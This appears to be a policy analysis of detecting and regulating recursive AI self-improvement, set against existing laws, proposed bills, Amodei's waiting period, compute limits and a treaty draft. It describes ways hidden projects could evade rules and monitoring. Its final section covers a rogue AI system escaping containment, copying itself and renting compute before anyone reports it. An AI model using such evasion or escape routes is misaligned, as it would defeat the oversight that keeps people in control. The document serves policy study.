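Sceptics reply that detection works best on operations nobody is trying to hide. The small sites in Rahman's study, for example, would escape thermal and electrical monitoring, and a regulator who found one might not be able to prove that it was part of a larger training run. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed for a given capability, while the smallest site a satellite can find stays roughly the same.

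Supporters of detection are mostly right about sites with 100,000 chips or more. Such a site uses as much electricity as a small city, and its construction would be hard to miss. A state might hide one, but a private company almost certainly could not. At around 10,000 chips, they are right about ordinary buildings but much less so about sites whose owners have paid to hide them.

The sceptics are right that physical searches would probably fail to find 1,000 chips. An authority would have to rely on sales records, cloud bills and informants, which could each work but are not dependable. The sceptics are also right that almost every method in use today would probably fail to find 16 chips. Only a complete register of chips with secure location checks would change that, and it would still miss many older chips.

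A project spread over many small sites is easier to find than any one of its sites. A project the size of the chip-day example would need 25,000 sites, each using only 24 kilowatts, but together they would draw 600 megawatts and contain 400,000 chips. Satellites would be of little help in finding such a project, but sales records and whistleblowers might well expose it.

An authority can find a lawful laboratory's buildings, as the supporters say, but the sceptics are right that this does not show who is doing the research. To recognise self-improvement there, the authority would need the laboratory's internal records and some way to check them.

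## Which rules would reach it

An authority can demand a laboratory's internal records only if a law entitles it to them. Legislators wrote most of today's AI laws with released models in mind, but a company could go through several cycles of self-improvement before releasing anything.

### The law at the end of 2026

The European Union's AI Act applies to developers that place a general-purpose model on the EU market. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, so the developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

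However, the Act exempts research and testing before release. Its preamble also exempts models that a company uses purely for internal processes, provided these processes don't affect people's rights and aren't essential to a product or service for others. A lawyer could argue that an AI system that does research is essential to the commercial model it helps to build, but that argument would not apply to a project that sold nothing.

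California's SB 53 does more about internal use. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but most of its duties apply only to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework that covers extensive internal use, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation but has no power under the law to stop the research. New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

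| Rule | What triggers a duty | Experiments | Models used only by their developer | Whom it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Releasing a general-purpose model in the EU, with extra duties above 10^25 FLOP | Exempt before release | Mostly exempt | Projects that release nothing there |
| California's SB 53 | Training above 10^26 FLOP, and for most duties revenue above $500 million | No separate duty | Covered by risk assessments and reports | Projects with smaller runs or, for most duties, little revenue |
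| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Much the same | Much the same | Much the same |
| US export rule on rentals | Supplying computing above about 750 H100s to companies tied to China or another embargoed country | Covered, because the rule counts computing capacity | Covered for the same reason | American laboratories, and customers who conceal a Chinese parent |
| White House accord | A company's signature | Left to the company | Left to the company | Anyone who did not sign, and in practice anyone who breaks it |

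The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes it as advocating steps similar to Anthropic's own commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Auditors could in principle see automated research that no law requires a company to disclose, but a company that shut them out would break only a voluntary commitment.

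### Why a threshold on one training run misses the process

The roughly 400,000 chips in the chip-day example, working all year, would perform about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. That is enough for 500 training runs just below the European threshold or 50 just below the Californian one. A project that wanted a leading model would eventually need a larger run, but it could do much of its research first. If smaller models were good enough, it might never cross either threshold.

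Both laws add up the compute that goes into a single model. California's law includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer that kept improving the same model could cross the threshold in small steps. Neither law adds together the compute for separate experimental models, even if the developer used what it learned from each one to build the next.

A project that started from someone else's open-weight model might also avoid the European duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally counts as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

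The computing used by AI systems that do research is also largely outside these totals. If 1,000 copies of a trillion-parameter model each wrote 100 tokens a second, at two operations per parameter for each token, they would use about 6 × 10^24 FLOP in a year. That would be below the European threshold even if all of it counted as training.

Governments could lower the thresholds, but most of the additional runs covered would be ordinary research. At the speed in the chip-day example, 1,000 chips perform 10^23 FLOP in about three days. A regulator that required reports on every run of that size would hear from many universities and small companies, and would still not learn whether AI systems had designed the runs.

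### Bills that cover internal use

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the think tank IFP (the Institute for Progress), describe two federal bills that would reach further inside a laboratory. The FRONTIER Act, the bill with the emergency power to suspend internal use, would also make developers:

- explain publicly how they review risk assessments before using a model internally
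- send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use
- report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including whether internal use was involved.

The other bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, comes closer to naming self-improvement. It would require a report on an internal model that had shown, "when unprompted", that it could materially speed up or automate AI research. The requirement depends on what a model can do, so a company could not avoid it by splitting a training run. But staff at Anthropic mostly direct the AI systems that assist them, and a company might argue that research done on instruction is not "unprompted".

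IFP wants Congress to require companies to be transparent about how they manage the risks of automated research, and to protect whistleblowers. Disclosing information about the underlying science would be voluntary. Its 23 recommendations also cover better verification technology, more expertise in government and preparation for international agreements. Each measure had to be worth having even if automated research turned out to be harmless, and it could not systematically disadvantage the more careful laboratories.

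If slowing down became necessary, IFP would first define the threshold at which automated research was likely to pose severe risks. Once a company crossed it, the government would give the company incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the drawbacks, so their recommendations are mainly meant to keep the option open.

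RAND's paper, by Sarma and colleagues, similarly looks for policies that would work well whether self-improvement turned out to be fast or slow. Rules could help with two problems it identifies: the lack of systematic reporting on automated research, and research agents' access to a laboratory's secrets. A reporting duty would address the first and a security standard the second, and neither would require officials to predict the pace of progress.

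Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which, according to Tech Trenches, only the Commerce Department could ask a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The court could also halt internal use, which the commentator thezvi considers a big improvement on earlier rules. But he points out that the Hugging Face attack caused far less harm than that, and he thinks the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that such a power needs safeguards against abuse, but agreed that the standard of proof can't be so high that nobody ever uses the power.

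Some proposals would go much further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently ban "superintelligent" AI. Eight states are suing OpenAI, asking a court to stop the company from creating models capable of recursive self-improvement until it can ensure that the models will be aligned with human values. An injunction would cover research inside OpenAI regardless of how much compute it used, but it would bind only OpenAI.

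### Amodei's waiting period

In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for mandatory testing that covered automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September, he proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): placing outside evaluators in each company, coordination among democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. In his essay of 30 November, he turned these proposals into an outline for legislation.

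Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises the five parts of Amodei's proposal. Frontier companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use. Outside evaluators would get access similar to an employee's. A waiting period would limit the use of new models in AI research. Regulators could also block models that crossed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute, but he doesn't propose specific thresholds.

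The waiting period is the part aimed most directly at self-improvement. After finishing a significantly more capable frontier model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.

Anthropic has adopted a much shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that this period could get longer. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, also lists a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next base model, and the transfer of more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards.

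A fixed wait would matter more if development cycles got shorter. The table shows how much longer a cycle would take if no useful work could happen during the wait.

| Length of a cycle without a wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 8% longer | 33% longer | 50% longer |
| 90 days | 16% longer | 67% longer | 100% longer |
| 30 days | 47% longer | 200% longer | 300% longer |

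The real effect would be smaller because the company could continue its research with the previous model. Still, a 60-day minimum would rule out the most extreme scenario wherever companies obeyed it, because Toby Ord's condition for infinite growth requires the time per cycle to shrink towards zero.

Anthropic's recent pace suggests that the longer wait, of 60 to 90 days, would have some effect even today. Three of its internal models finished training between July and October 2026. If each had counted as a significant advance, the longer wait would have kept the July model out of capability research until September or October, and by then at least one newer model had finished training. A 14-day wait would have made much less difference.

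What the rule covers depends heavily on its definitions. A developer might build a series of models, using each to build the next, with none "significantly" more capable than the one before. It might also claim that a model was still in training while using an unfinished version for research. A regulator could respond by adding up the improvements over a year and counting time from the first internal use.

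Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that the voluntary wait is far too short. If six more generations of Claude would take Anthropic past the point where it could stop its AI, six 14-day waits would delay that by only 84 days, while the waits in Amodei's proposed law would delay it by 360 to 540 days. The longer delay is more serious, but Häggström wants Anthropic to stop even if its competitors do not.

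Tech Trenches objects on more practical grounds that the essay gives outsiders no way to check the 14 days. Anthropic decides what counts as safety work and publishes no log of the jobs that used the new model. Its evaluators could perhaps check, since Amodei intended them to verify such commitments. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that laboratories have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Until outsiders can see the records, the 14-day rule is useful mainly as a trial of how a law might work.

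### Limiting research compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes to making its models more capable. In the paper's example, this share falls from 66% to 20%, and serving customers takes 51%. The company does not have to switch off any chips, so the limit may cost it less revenue than a pause would.

Each company would log the chip-hours, chip type, user, model and data for each workload. It would convert different chips to a common unit, separate capabilities research from other work and publish the totals. This would cover experiments as well as final runs, unlike thresholds on single training runs. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have a strong incentive to mislabel their work. With stricter auditing, they think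 the error could stay around 6%.

The formula Tadepalli used for Anthropic gives a rough estimate of how much a limit on research compute would slow software progress. Cutting research compute from 66 units to 20 would reduce the pace to about 58% of its former level if research labour stayed the same. If AI systems did all the research and their inference compute fell by the same proportion, the pace would fall to about 30%. The effect of a limit would therefore depend on whether it covered the compute used to run AI systems that do research.

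A limit set as a share of total compute would also weaken as the company grew. OpenAI reports that its computing capacity, measured in gigawatts, roughly tripled in each of 2024 and 2025. If a company's total compute grew at that rate, 20% of it would exceed 66% of the original total after about 13 months. A limit in chip-hours would not weaken in this way, although better algorithms would still let the company do more with each chip-hour.

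Amodei's wait would keep the newest model away from the research for a time, while this compute limit would restrict how much research any model could do. A law could combine them, and both would need much the same records. Neither would do much about a project that kept no honest records, because both depend on a known company whose computers someone can audit.

### A limit between countries

On paper, the draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would also apply to hidden projects. It would limit training runs to 10^24 FLOP, a five-hundredth of the run in the chip-day example, and require registration of clusters larger than 16 H100s. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce these rules, track chips and verify how owners used them. The limit for further training of an existing model would be lower, at 10^23 FLOP, so a project could not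 avoid the rules by starting with a large open-weight model.

The agreement would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. This is a major restriction on science, but without it, caps on hardware would leave a large gap, since Barnett found that about half of the innovations he studied would have been possible on eight H100s. The ban would be much harder to verify than the chip limits, because researchers can develop ideas at a whiteboard without using any registered chips.

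Scher and his co-authors think the agreement could forestall superintelligence if countries adopted it today. They acknowledge that better AI or new development methods could make it less effective, and that the political will does not yet exist. As Rahman showed, two small sites would be enough to exceed the main training limit. The agreement would therefore depend heavily on inspectors and informants, and the countries involved would have to lower its limits as algorithms improved.

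Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Amodei's first essay proposed a less drastic measure, an international speed limit on self-improvement. He compared it to the SALT treaties that limited nuclear missiles and described it as just at the edge of what is possible. If such a treaty covered only the largest developers, it would need less intrusive checks than MIRI's, but it would not restrict small projects.

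### Objections and replies

Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional that the risks of using AI to improve AI do not justify banning it. Developers have done this for years, and he thinks much of the debate confuses an ordinary practice with a dangerous one. The same abilities that could help design a dangerous chemical could produce better materials or medicines. Laboratories also rely on capable AI to monitor other systems, strengthen security and study how models work, so a ban could make AI less safe.

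This argument is strong against a general ban but weaker against a temporary wait. Amodei's proposal would let companies keep using older models for any research and new ones for safety research. But Ball points out that work on interpretability and alignment can also improve capabilities, so someone would have to judge which borderline cases qualify for the safety exemption.

In February 2026, Ball wrote in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published in Hyperdimensional, that automated AI research would change the field enough to merit targeted policy. He supports embedded evaluators, incident disclosure, strong cybersecurity and audits for the largest companies, and he wants laws that keep people in practical control of AI development. He and Amodei disagree mainly about whether to slow the research while people still direct it.

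Inspection can expose trade secrets, because workload logs and internal messages contain them and each person with access could leak them. Tech Trenches adds that a company that has just raised $81 billion can easily afford government testing, an embedded evaluator and a long wait, while a smaller company trying to reach the frontier would face the same requirements with much less money. IFP worries more generally about creating a regulator that a few companies could use to concentrate power.

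Supporters reply that the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and that bank supervisors already work inside private firms. Companies could report confidentially and reuse records they already keep for managing their chips. These arguments make the burden look tolerable for a few very large laboratories. They are a weaker defence of MIRI's proposal, which would put every cluster above 16 H100s under supervision, including many unrelated to advanced AI.

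A third objection is that a country or company that slowed down would lose its lead to those that did not. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If they lost a full 90 days on each generation, and Chinese developers kept their pace, the lead would disappear after two to four generations.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to copy and fewer good algorithms to steal. The evidence on how followers learn gives this some support. The effect would weaken as Chinese developers came to rely more on their own discoveries, and a project that had already copied a model good enough for research might hardly slow down.

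Amodei would also tighten export controls and limit China's remote use of data centres. He supports three bills, listed by thezvi as the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. These measures could protect part of America's lead while its companies waited, but they could also make China less willing to negotiate, so the two parts of his strategy may conflict.

### A developer that evades its own country's rules

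A large American laboratory that hid its research would mainly risk breaking SB 53, which California's attorney general enforces. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than 0.02% of what Anthropic spent on computing for research, training and internal use in the first half of 2026. An employee's report and the resulting publicity would probably worry the company more than the fine.

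A small hidden project might break no AI law. It could stay below 10^26 FLOP, earn no revenue and release nothing in Europe. The US rule on renting chips would not apply either, unless the project's headquarters or parent company were in a restricted country.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department act against a known developer in an emergency. Amodei's proposed law would probably exempt a small project until it approached the frontier. To enforce limits on research compute, regulators would need to know whose compute to count. A register of chips or clusters is the only proposal here that would apply regardless of a project's revenue, purpose or capabilities. If a national authority ran the register, possessing an unregistered cluster would itself be an offence, so inspectors would not have to prove that AI systems were doing the research.

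### A state, or a company under its protection

California and Brussels could do little about a secret project that a foreign government supported. The US Commerce Department could deny it chips or rented computing power, and prosecutors could pursue suppliers within their reach, but chips already in the country would keep working. At the end of 2025, China had more than four times the 400,000 chips in the chip-day example, counting both legal and smuggled ones, though they belong to many owners and most are presumably in use.

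Only an agreement the state had accepted could limit its use of these chips. Under MIRI's draft, the coalition would verify compliance and its members would respond to violations. No such agreement exists between the United States and China. Reuters reported that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The channel could help prevent misunderstandings after an accident, but it does not restrict training or give either side a right to inspect.

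The first reactions to Amodei's September essay were not promising. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb China's development. The later agreement to talk suggests that both governments see some shared risk, but a limit on self-improvement would require much more trust, or much better verification, than a hotline.

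### An AI system without an operator

Every law in the table puts its duties on people or companies. A rogue AI system could not pay a fine, and a ban on its behaviour would work only if someone could stop the machines it was using. Its developer would be the obvious party to hold responsible. Amodei argues that companies should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they followed every AI regulation.

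Reporting rules could at least bring in the authorities sooner. Anthropic's draft bill would require a report when a model broke out of containment and gained access to outside systems, and the FRONTIER Act would require one within 72 hours of a critical safety incident. In Air and colleagues' tests, one replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so a system might have made many copies before a report was filed. The developer would also have to notice the escape before reporting it, and in the largest incident of the summer the developer did not notice promptly.

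If the system ran on an open-weight model, the original developer might be abroad and have no control over the copy. Enforcement would then fall to cloud companies that could close the system's accounts, owners who could disconnect stolen machines, and police who could obtain orders to seize them. Identity checks on customers would make it harder for the system to rent many chips. If the machines were in several countries, the authorities would need each other's help, and for incidents involving the United States and China, the new channel might be the quickest way to ask for it.
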